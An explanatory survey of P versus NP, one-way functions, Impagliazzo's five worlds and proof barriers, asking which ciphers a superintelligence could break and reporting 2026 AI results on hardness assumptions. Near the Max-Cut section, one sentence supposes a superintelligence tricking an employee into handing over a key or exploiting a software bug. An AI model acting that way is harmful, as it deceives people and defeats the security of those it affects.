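# What complexity theorists say about superintelligence and the hardness assumptions behind cryptography

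## P versus NP, one-way functions, and why their hardness is unproven

Cryptography keeps messages private and lets recipients check where they came from. Most of it depends on problems that are easy to pose and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. The usual example is factoring. An ordinary computer can multiply two large primes in an instant, but nobody has published a fast way for it to recover the primes from their product. If someone did, RSA, one of the most widely used encryption schemes, would no longer be secure. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) points out that basically no problem has been proved hard in the way cryptographers need.

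That gap matters more as AI systems get better at mathematics. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would still run algorithms on physical computers, so it could not efficiently solve a problem proven to have no efficient algorithm. But cryptography currently relies on problems that are only widely believed to have no efficient algorithm, and a superintelligence might find one. The reasons for the lack of proof lie in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require.

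### P, NP and a formula small enough to check by hand

Complexity theorists measure an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with n, the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve the problem doesn't need the witness. The P versus NP question is whether NP contains any problems that are not in P.

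The standard example of an NP problem is 3SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Take this one:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z) and (x or not y) and (not x or y) and (y or not z)

The third and fourth clauses force x and y to be equal. If both are false, the first clause makes z true, and then the fifth clause fails. So both must be true, the second clause makes z false, and all five clauses hold. Anyone can check the "yes" answer in a few seconds by setting x and y to true and z to false in each clause.

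Adding a sixth clause, (not y or z), gives a formula used in *P ?= NP*, a survey by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017). The only solution to the first five clauses fails the sixth, so the answer becomes "no". No single assignment can prove this to a doubter, so one has to argue that no solution exists or check all eight assignments.

With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments. Schöning's 1999 algorithm is faster than trying them all, taking about (4/3)ⁿ steps for n variables, but at n = 300 that is still around 3 × 10³⁷. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic went further and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3SAT takes exponential time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, counts this result as slight evidence against P ≠ NP. But no known algorithm for 3SAT runs in polynomial time.

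The Cook–Levin theorem implies that a fast algorithm for 3SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The proof turns the checker for the other problem into a circuit of logic gates, then turns each gate into clauses. For instance, a gate that outputs c = a AND b becomes (a or not c) and (b or not c) and (not a or not b or c). Theorists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete. They have found many such problems, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other.

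P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis had been proved. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the manuscripts brought P versus NP any closer to an answer.

### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to run backwards. Multiplying two large primes is the informal example. Formally, let f turn a string of n bits into another string. Then f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and if, for every efficient randomized algorithm A and every polynomial q,

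Pr[ f(A(f(x))) = f(x) ] < 1/q(n)

for a random n-bit x, once n is large enough. In words: hand the attacker f(x), and the chance that it comes back with any input giving the same output is negligible, smaller than one over any fixed power of n.

The randomness of x is important here. P and NP are worst-case notions, so a problem is outside P if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, but a cipher is worthless if its messages are only sometimes hard to decode. For this reason, *Generic case complexity and One-Way functions* (2008) notes, cryptographers do not define one-way functions through classes such as P and NP, and they let the attacker make random choices.

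If P = NP, there are no one-way functions. Suppose an attacker has a fast algorithm for every NP problem and wants the prime factors of 77. The attacker can use it to check whether 77 has a factor, other than 1 and 77, whose four-digit binary form starts with 0. This is an NP question because the factor itself is the witness. The answer is yes. The attacker then checks in turn for a factor starting with 00, 010 and 0110. Each answer is no, so each remaining digit is 1, and after four questions the attacker has the factor 0111, or 7.

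The same procedure inverts any f that is easy to compute. Given y, the attacker asks whether some x with f(x) = y begins with 0, fixes the first bit according to the answer, and moves on to the next bit. A proposed x can be checked quickly by computing f(x), so each question is in NP. If P = NP, each of the n questions can be answered in polynomial time, and the attacker always finds a valid input, although the definition of a one-way function allows only a negligible chance of success.

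Finding a decryption key is usually a search of this kind, because one can test whether a key works. The exceptions Aaronson lists are the one-time pad, which needs a shared key as long as all the messages combined, and quantum key distribution, which needs special hardware. Neither depends on a problem being hard to compute.

### What a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open

Turned round, the argument gives an implication: if one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP. A further implication sits above it. Public-key cryptography, the kind that lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret, requires one-way functions. Every public-key scheme has a program that turns random bits into a matching public and secret key. An attacker who could run that program backwards, from the public key to random bits that produce it, could run it forwards again and read off a working secret key.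 So the chain is:

public-key cryptography ⇒ one-way functions ⇒ P ≠ NP

One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. Whether P ≠ NP is enough to guarantee that they exist is a long-standing open question, according to Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity*. P ≠ NP would mean that 3SAT has hard instances, but these might be so rare or strange that no one ever encounters one. For some problems, such as the discrete logarithm (finding the exponent given the base and the result in modular arithmetic), theorists can show that if any instances are hard, nearly all are. They have not shown this for any NP-complete problem.

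Even hard random instances would not be enough for cryptography, because whoever sets up a cipher needs a hard instance together with its solution, which is the secret. Aaronson proves that one-way functions exist exactly when one can quickly generate 3SAT formulas with planted solutions that no efficient algorithm finds. To make such a formula from a one-way function f, the maker picks a secret random x, computes f(x), and uses the Cook–Levin translation to write "find an input that gives f(x)" as a list of clauses.

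One-way functions are enough to build symmetric encryption, where both parties already share a secret key. Goldwasser's *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* describes them as both necessary and sufficient for secure digital signatures. Public-key encryption seems to need more, such as a trapdoor, which is secret information that lets only its owner invert the function easily. The candidates for public-key encryption come from factoring, discrete logarithms and short vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). All of these have far more structure than any known NP-complete problem, and attackers look for structure they can exploit.

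A proof of P ≠ NP would not show that RSA or any other cipher is safe. In *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) explains to a financial journalist that P ≠ NP is necessary but not sufficient for cryptography based on hard problems. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities, from P = NP to secure public-key cryptography, into five worlds.

### Growth rates and 256-bit keys

The results so far concern how difficulty grows with input length. The definition of a one-way function requires the attacker to fail only "once n is large enough", and P ≠ NP is likewise a statement about inputs of unlimited length. Cryptographers call this kind of security asymptotic. A bank wants concrete security, which is the number of operations it takes to break a key of the fixed length it actually uses, such as 256 bits. A function could still count as one-way even if an attack quickly broke every key up to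 a million bits long and its running time grew rapidly only beyond that length.

Aaronson contrasts an algorithm that takes 1.0000001ⁿ steps with one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰. At n = 256, the exponential algorithm finishes in about one step, while the polynomial one needs 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ steps, far more than it would take to try all 2²⁵⁶ keys.

If P = NP, then Leonid Levin's universal search, which is already published, solves every NP search problem in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving each a little more time every round, checks their outputs, and stops at the first valid solution. If one of those programs is fast, the whole search also runs in polynomial time. But the search is useless in practice, because running all the other programs slows it down astronomically. Lipton (2012), in *why we lose sleep some nights*, calls an algorithm too slow to run "galactic", and thinks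 modern cryptography could survive a proof of P = NP that came with a galactic algorithm. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, similarly told Basu and Sabin (2026), in *AI's assault on the impossible*, that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

Even a galactic algorithm for 3SAT, one that runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use, would be a reason to start replacing ciphers, because a practical one might follow. Most problems in P that people care about have algorithms with small exponents. Where the first algorithm was slow, as with linear programming and primality testing, later ones were often much faster or ran faster in practice than their proven bounds.

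Conversely, Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could still do well on the instances people care about. In an older blog post, *NSA*, Aaronson describes his cryptographer friends' excitement over attacks that still take exponential time. Such an attack makes no difference to a complexity theorist, but it matters to anyone whose keys are short enough for it to break. Engineers choose key lengths by estimating how much computation the best known attack needs and adding a margin, but no theorem supports the estimate.

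### Why nobody has a proof

In 1955 the mathematician John Nash conjectured in a letter to the US National Security Agency that, for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. He said he could not prove it and added, "Nor do I expect it to be proven."

There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different yes-or-no functions of n bits and far fewer small circuits, so almost every function needs a circuit of roughly 2ⁿ/n gates. But this counting argument does not identify a specific hard function, let alone one in NP. Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that no efficient algorithm, including any nobody has thought of, solves a particular NP problem such as 3SAT. Fortnow counts every possible setting of a neural network's weights among the algorithms to rule out, and he doubts that anyone understands computation well enough to do this.

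Failed proofs that P ≠ NP tend to rely on arguments that would also show easy problems to be hard. Vinay Deolalikar's 2010 attempt relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3SAT formulas, but critics soon pointed out that XORSAT, a similar problem with a fast algorithm, has the same properties. A correct proof must also exclude polynomial-time algorithms for 3SAT without excluding the faster-than-exponential ones that the October refutation implies.

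Theorists have turned some of these failures into theorems, known as barriers, which rule out whole families of proofs.

Baker, Gill and Solovay identified relativization in 1975. An argument relativizes if it still works when every machine is given the same oracle, an imaginary device that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. Some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so no argument that relativizes can settle the question. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, gives this as the model of a formal barrier. The main technique it rules out is diagonalization, the self-referential method behind Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide whether every other program halts.

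Around 1990 theorists found a way past relativization by rewriting logical formulas as polynomials and evaluating them at values other than 0 and 1. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique cannot by itself prove that P differs from NP, a limit they called the algebrization barrier. Results proved this way still hold when machines can use a suitably enriched oracle, and one such oracle makes P equal to NP.

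The natural proofs barrier, which Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich published in 1993, links the difficulty of proving hardness to cryptography. It applies to proofs that some function needs large circuits, which typically find a property that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich observed that this property usually has two other features. A program can test whether a function on n input bits has it in time polynomial in 2ⁿ, the size of the function's complete table of outputs, and a random function has it with probability at least 1/nᵏ for some constant k.

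Small circuits compute pseudorandom functions from a short secret key, and no efficient test can distinguish these functions from truly random ones. But the test for the property would do so, because it accepts a fair share of random functions and rejects every function that has small circuits, so the functions would not be pseudorandom after all. The lower bound, as Aaronson puts it in *A Woitian links, links, links post (slightly stale but still edible)*, would "bite its own tail". If pseudorandom functions exist that withstand even tests running in time polynomial in 2ⁿ, then no natural proof can show that an NP problem lies beyond polynomial-size circuits. Naor and Reingold constructed functions that are this strong if factoring or the discrete logarithm is hard enough, so if either problem is that hard, no natural proof can show it.

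Aaronson explains that a natural proof that factoring and the discrete logarithm take a long time would also yield an algorithm for solving them, and the longer the time it established, the faster the algorithm would be. At best, such a proof could show that these problems require "half-exponential" time, a function that becomes exponential when applied twice.

The barriers constrain methods of proof, whether a person or a machine uses them, but they do not make P ≠ NP unprovable. Diagonalization avoids the natural proofs barrier because it exploits something specific about one function instead of treating it as a typical random one. In 2011 Ryan Williams combined diagonalization with other techniques to get past all three barriers at once, though only for a much weaker statement than P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP,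 that also end in a diagonalization. Aaronson expects that this step gets them past the natural proofs barrier, but he could not yet say how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization.

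## What a superintelligence could gain in each of Impagliazzo's five worlds

Nobody can prove that any practical cipher is secure, but theorists have proved a limit for attackers who can only guess the key. Suppose an attacker can test n-bit keys but learns only whether each one is right. Each wrong guess eliminates one of the 2ⁿ possible keys, so the chance of finding a random key within k different guesses is k/2ⁿ. Greater intelligence doesn't improve this chance, because every order of guessing works equally well.

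A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, an attacker would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

A quantum computer can find the key in fewer steps. It can work on all the keys at once, but reading the result gives only one of them. The chance of seeing a particular key is the square of a number called its amplitude, which starts at 1/2^(n/2) for every key. Each step of Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm raises the right key's amplitude by about twice its starting value, so after roughly 2^(n/2) steps it is close to 1. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved that no quantum algorithm can do this in substantially fewer steps. A 128-bit key takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or 18 seconds at 10¹⁸ steps a second and about 580,000 years at a million steps a second. Doubling the key to 256 bits brings the number of steps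 back up to 2¹²⁸.

In late 2026 AI systems proved further limits of this kind, for problems where an algorithm can only look up the bits of a hidden string. One is that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random bits superpolynomially faster than an ordinary computer, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Most experts had expected this result.

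Real ciphers have public designs, and a cleverer attacker may find a pattern that makes guessing unnecessary. For example, Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time by exploiting a repeating pattern in modular arithmetic. Barak (2017) writes in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* that practitioners count any attack faster than 2ⁿ as a weakness, and that many ciphers they call broken would still take exponential time to crack, with a smaller exponent. He adds that designing a strong cipher gets much easier if users accept one that runs 100 times slower, for example with 1,000 rounds of scrambling instead of 10.

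### Professor Grouse against Gauss

How much structure there is for a superintelligence to exploit depends on which of the five worlds we live in. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) illustrates them with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. Gauss's schoolteacher told the class to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss found the answer at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating him. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer Grouse can later show to the class, so the problem has to be in NP.

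| World | Does P = NP? | Are random NP problems easy? | Do one-way functions exist? | Is public-key cryptography possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Heuristica | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pessiland | No | No | No | No |
| Minicrypt | No | No | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Impagliazzo assumes that the inhabitants of each world know every efficient algorithm that exists there. Real people do not, so a superintelligence could gain by finding algorithms they have missed, though it could not change which world we live in. Impagliazzo also ignores whether an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useful.

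### Algorithmica

In Algorithmica, Gauss always wins because he can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one. Engineers could state what they want from a chip and get the best possible layout. A learning program could find the simplest rule that reproduces an expert's decisions, and computers could find a proof in time roughly equal to its length.

Much of this would be available to anyone with the algorithm, and in a sense everyone already has it, because Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, works out how long the search takes for factoring. The first program gets half the computing time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If program number i is the fastest factoring algorithm, the whole search takes at most about 2ⁱ times as long as that program alone.

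So as the inputs grow, no intelligence can beat universal search by more than a constant factor, though that constant may be astronomical. If each extra bit of program length halves a program's share of the time, a 1,000-bit program runs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, times slower inside the search than on its own. Someone who knows which program to run avoids that slowdown. A superintelligence is a program, so it appears somewhere on the list, but if it fills a terabyte, universal search is only guaranteed to be at most about 2 to the power 8 × 10¹² times slower. Marcus Hutter's version of the search reduces the factor to 5 but adds a large fixed amount of running time.

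In Algorithmica, all the practical gain from intelligence could therefore lie in the constant factor in an algorithm's running time. A superintelligence might have an algorithm that breaks ciphers fast enough to be useful, while everyone else had only one that was too slow.

With such an algorithm, a superintelligence could break any cipher that reuses a short key. Hiding the cipher's design would not help, because the superintelligence could reconstruct the design from a few messages and their encryptions. People would have to prove who they were by physical means, such as a measurement that is hard to forge.

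The one-time pad would remain secure, as it does in all five worlds. Suppose the sender adds a new random digit from a secret key to each digit of the message and drops the tens, so that 7 plus 5 becomes 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing about the message digit, because each possible message digit gives 2 with exactly one key digit. A superintelligence could list all the keys and still not know which one the sender used.

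### Heuristica and Pessiland

Heuristica contains hard NP problems, but they are also hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day, and a year to find one that takes Gauss more than a month. For most purposes, a superintelligence would gain as much as it would in Algorithmica.

One difference Impagliazzo points out is that in Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long someone took to think of it. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as to think up, and each solution raises the next problem. If the first takes an hour to think up, it takes two to solve. The second comes up after three hours, so it takes six to solve, and the tenth takes about four and a half years. A long chain of research could therefore stall even though random problems are easy.

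Cryptography does no better here than in Algorithmica. A user could spend a long time preparing a hard problem to use as identification, but an eavesdropper could solve it in about the same time. Attackers are also usually willing to spend far more effort than ordinary users.

Impagliazzo calls Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds. In it, the teacher Grouse can easily produce problems that his student Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. If he tried to generate a problem together with its answer, Gauss could run the generator backwards, recover Grouse's random choices and read off the answer. Cryptography needs hard problems whose creator knows the answer, so the hard problems in Pessiland are no use to it.

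In Pessiland, a superintelligence could break every cipher except those like the one-time pad, but many problems in science and engineering would stay as hard for it as for everyone else. It could also learn to predict an unknown program's behaviour by watching the program's inputs and outputs, and it could compress data almost to the theoretical limit if it knew the process that produced the data.

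### Minicrypt

In Minicrypt, Grouse can finally embarrass Gauss in front of the class. He picks a secret x, applies a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for any input that gives f(x). Gauss cannot find one, and Grouse can then reveal x to the class.

In Minicrypt, people who already share a secret could encrypt their messages safely against a superintelligence. They could also sign documents and prove their identity. But a superintelligence could break every scheme that lets strangers agree on a secret over a public line. A bank would have to deliver a key to each customer, perhaps on a card, before the two could communicate privately. Secure elections over a public channel would be impossible.

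The evidence for one-way functions is much broader than for public-key cryptography. Barak writes that "you can't throw a rock without hitting a one-way function", because combining enough simple operations usually gives something hard to invert. Candidates include everyday ciphers, hash functions, and puzzles such as finding a group of mutual friends that someone has hidden in a random network. An attack on one doesn't necessarily affect the others.

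Public-key schemes need more structure because they depend on a trapdoor. Bitansky, Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2016) observe in *Structure vs Hardness through the Obfuscation Lens* that structure may be what enables advanced cryptography, but also casts doubt on whether the problems are hard.

Barak finds only two main families of public-key schemes. One is based on factoring and discrete logarithms. Ordinary computers can factor an n-bit number in time that grows very roughly like e to the cube root of n, which is why RSA keys are thousands of bits long while symmetric keys need only 128 or 256. Shor's algorithm would break the whole family on a large enough quantum computer.

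The other family uses lattices and error-correcting codes. Its schemes hide a secret in equations with a little random noise added. Without the noise, school algebra would recover the secret. But the noise must be small for decryption to work, which gives the problem extra structure. An efficient algorithm for NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems where both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly, would break all the lattice schemes that Barak surveyed. Most experts believe no such algorithm exists. Still, many candidate one-way functions have no comparable weakness.

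In the 1970s, Ralph Merkle came close to building public-key encryption from any one-way function f, which would let cryptographers avoid relying on structure. In his scheme, Alice picks a billion secret inputs at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities and publishes f of each. Bob tries random inputs until one of his outputs is on her list, which takes about a billion attempts, and tells her which output it was. Both now know the same input, but an eavesdropper has to search through about 10¹⁸ possibilities to find it.

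An attacker who makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second would finish in one second. To make the search last 10¹³ years, Alice and Bob would each have to do almost 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that schemes treating f as a sealed box cannot do much better than this kind of polynomial gap, and Barak and Mahmoody later proved that Merkle's quadratic gap is the best such schemes can achieve. These limits might not apply to a construction that uses the inner workings of f. One known approach uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code without changing what it does, but in 2017 the candidate obfuscation schemes needed much stronger assumptions than lattice encryption.

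### Cryptomania

In Cryptomania, Grouse can humiliate Gauss completely. Grouse and his favourite pupil talk in front of the class and agree on a problem that both of them can answer. Gauss hears every word and still cannot solve the problem. In this world, strangers could communicate privately and groups could compute with their members' secrets without revealing them, no matter how intelligent the eavesdropper.

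Today's ciphers would not necessarily be safe in Cryptomania, which only requires some secure public-key scheme to exist. A superintelligence might break RSA and lattice encryption and leave people looking for a replacement. Impagliazzo thought this world the closest to the real one, but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995 it depended entirely on the difficulty of factoring and discrete logarithms.

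Barak imagines a mathematician solving both problems in December 1977, months after RSA became widely known. Scientists might then have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible and treated every later proposal as broken until proven otherwise. Yet the same problems would be hard in that history as in ours.

Even a modest advance in attacking lattice-based cryptography could be disruptive. Barak warns that it might force users to square the size of their public keys, and a protocol designed for 1,000-bit keys cannot easily switch to million-bit ones. If keys became that large, people might exchange them only with a few large companies and governments, and smaller firms would have to send their traffic through those organizations.

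### What P ≠ NP would rule out

In every world except Algorithmica, P ≠ NP, and some tasks are beyond any intelligence limited to polynomial time. For Max-Cut, theorists can say almost exactly where the limit lies. The task is to split a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Assigning each node to a group by coin toss puts half the links between the groups on average.

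In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method. Their algorithm gives each node an arrow in a space of many dimensions and efficiently turns the arrows so that those of linked nodes point as far apart as possible overall. It then splits the space in two at random and groups the nodes by the side their arrows fall on.

If the arrows at the two ends of a link make an angle θ, the slice separates them with probability θ/π. The first stage counts that link as (1 − cos θ)/2 of a cut, and the total over all links is never less than the best real cut. The ratio of the probability to the first-stage count is lowest when θ is about 134 degrees, where it is 0.742/0.845, or about 0.878. So if the best split cuts 1,000 links, the algorithm cuts at least about 878 on average.

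For three decades nobody knew whether a better method could guarantee more than 0.878. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) recounts that before October 2026, theorists had shown only that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. They also knew that 0.878 was the limit if Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture was true.

A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of variables, in which the value of one variable determines the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard once a small fraction of the constraints may fail.

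OpenAI released an AI's proof of the conjecture in October. The proof gives an efficient way to turn any 3SAT formula into a unique game. If the formula has a solution, some assignment satisfies almost all the game's constraints, and if not, no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction. Anyone who could efficiently tell the two cases apart could therefore solve 3SAT efficiently. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's release, describes a computer-checked version of the full theorem that spans 475 files. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had never doubted the conjecture, although many of her colleagues did. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes texts in which she calls the proof's central construction "some alien craziness".

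According to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the release also includes a direct proof for Max-Cut that does not rely on unique games. So if P ≠ NP, no superintelligence can have a polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees a cut at least 89% as large as the best one on every network.

The theorem concerns only the worst networks, so a superintelligence could still find an algorithm that gives nearly perfect cuts on the networks people meet in practice. Better guarantees are also possible for restricted networks. Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, show that if no node has more than d links, an efficient algorithm can beat 0.878 by an amount close to 1/d. They also show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can beat it by substantially more. They worked out the analysis of their algorithm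 in a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

Cryptography is often the strongest part of a secure system, so a superintelligence might do better to look for a software bug or trick an employee into handing over the key than to solve the hard problem the cryptography relies on.

### One problem that decides whether one-way functions exist

The Max-Cut theorem is of little use to cryptographers, because ciphers need problems that are hard on random instances. Levin constructed a function that is one-way if any one-way function exists, but it is artificial because it runs programs taken from its own input. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, found a natural problem whose hardness on random instances determines whether one-way functions exist.

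The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given n-bit string within a time limit t(n), such as n² steps. This length measures how far the string can be compressed. A million zeros have a very short program, but most strings have none much shorter than themselves, so answering "n" is nearly right for almost every string. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist exactly when the precise answer is mildly hard to find on average, meaning that every efficient algorithm gets it wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of strings, for some fixed polynomial p.

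To get a one-way function from this hardness, they define a function that takes a length and a program as input. The function cuts the program to that length, runs it within the time limit, and outputs the length and whatever the program printed. Anyone who could invert this function could solve the compression problem for a random string by trying each length in turn and taking the shortest one for which the inversion works.

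The other direction uses pseudorandom generators, which can be built from one-way functions and stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The seed and the generator's code together form a short description of the output, so an algorithm that measured compressibility perfectly could tell the output from a random string. But an algorithm that is right on most strings might fail on exactly these, because they are so rare. Liu and Pass therefore built generators that stretch the seed only slightly and preserve almost all its randomness, which makes the outputs common enough that the algorithm must get many of them right.

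A superintelligence that could solve this one problem in polynomial time, with an error rate below one over every fixed power of n, would show that one-way functions do not exist. Symmetric encryption with short keys, digital signatures and public-key cryptography would then all be asymptotically insecure. If no such algorithm exists, we live in either Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

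## What AI systems have done to hardness assumptions so far

Nobody has published an algorithm of that kind. But during 2026, AI systems refuted several hardness assumptions that most complexity theorists believed, and found new attacks on cryptographic schemes. They also proved one long-standing conjecture that a problem is hard. The table lists the main published results up to early December.

| Date (2026) | Assumption or scheme | Result | AI system | Check | Effect on ciphers in use |
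|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | HAWK signatures | Cost of recovering a HAWK-256 key falls from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ | Claude Mythos Preview | Working attack code | None: HAWK was only a candidate standard |
| 28 July | AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | Best attack becomes 200 to 800 times faster | Claude Mythos Preview | Two researchers, nearly a month | None: the full cipher stands |
| 5 October | 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths | Exponents fall from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995 | Internal Anthropic model | Write-up by two specialists | None |
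| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | False | OpenAI and Anthropic models | Computer-checked proofs | None: the gain starts at impossibly large inputs |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | True | Anthropic and OpenAI models | Computer-checked proofs | None |
| 30 November | Structured lattices | Much faster quantum attack as one parameter grows | Anthropic model | Assessment by outside cryptographers | No practical attack, but less long-term confidence |

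### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables. Schöning's algorithm takes (4/3)ⁿ steps, which corresponds to c = 0.415. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms that, for any fixed c above zero, take fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Both take 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, and both count a formula's solutions as well as deciding whether it has any.

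Majdoddin (2026) explains how Anthropic's version works in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The algorithm turns the counting problem into a sum over a network of K nodes. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and every node has a table of values for the strings it shares. The algorithm rewrites the requirement that nodes agree on their shared strings as a sum of positive and negative terms, each quick to evaluate. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process. Each extra level of repetition squares the number of nodes the method can handle and divides the exponent per shared bit by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit shrinks like 1/√log K, which produces the square root in the running time.

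P = NP does not follow, because the new exponent is still almost proportional to n. With a million variables, an n³-step algorithm takes about 2⁶⁰ steps. The new formula gives roughly 2^967,000 steps, even if the constant hidden in the O is 1.

The new algorithms do not speed up every NP problem either. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps, because translating it into 3SAT adds too many variables. Even a small increase in variables can cancel the gain. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solution must form a connected piece of a network. A natural translation of these problems uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the √log n that the new algorithms save.

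Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file matches the one in the paper, and Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes how volunteers addressed this and other gaps. Totó Busnello read both formal statements by hand, and Carlos Toledo reported computer checks that carry the results over from an abstract machine to a model of an ordinary computer. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper, but it is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs.

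Hundreds of published results assumed the refuted hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that most of them survive in a slightly weaker form. They propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out algorithms taking 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. For 3SAT formulas that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, the refuted hypothesis implied that a solution takes about 2^(√n) steps, and the older one still rules out algorithms taking 2^(n^0.49) steps.

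An attacker could write the search for a cipher's key as a 3SAT formula, but nobody could write one large enough for the new algorithms to help. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reported that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10,000 variables. Majdoddin compared the published bound with those of the best older algorithms and found that it improves on them only above about 10^10,192 clauses for formulas with equal numbers of clauses and variables. For 3SAT in general, the threshold was about 2^(2.2 × 10¹²) variables, a number with some 660 billion digits. OpenAI's main algorithm is exhaustive search below about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical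 3SAT solvers.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given integers add up to zero. An algorithm can solve it in about n² steps by sorting the list and, for each number, moving two markers inwards from the ends to look for a pair that cancels it. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps for n points. Theorists conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount.

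An internal Anthropic model lowered both exponents, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened its proof. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for networks with integer weights. If we ignore constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves 1.6% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the number of steps only on a list of about 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

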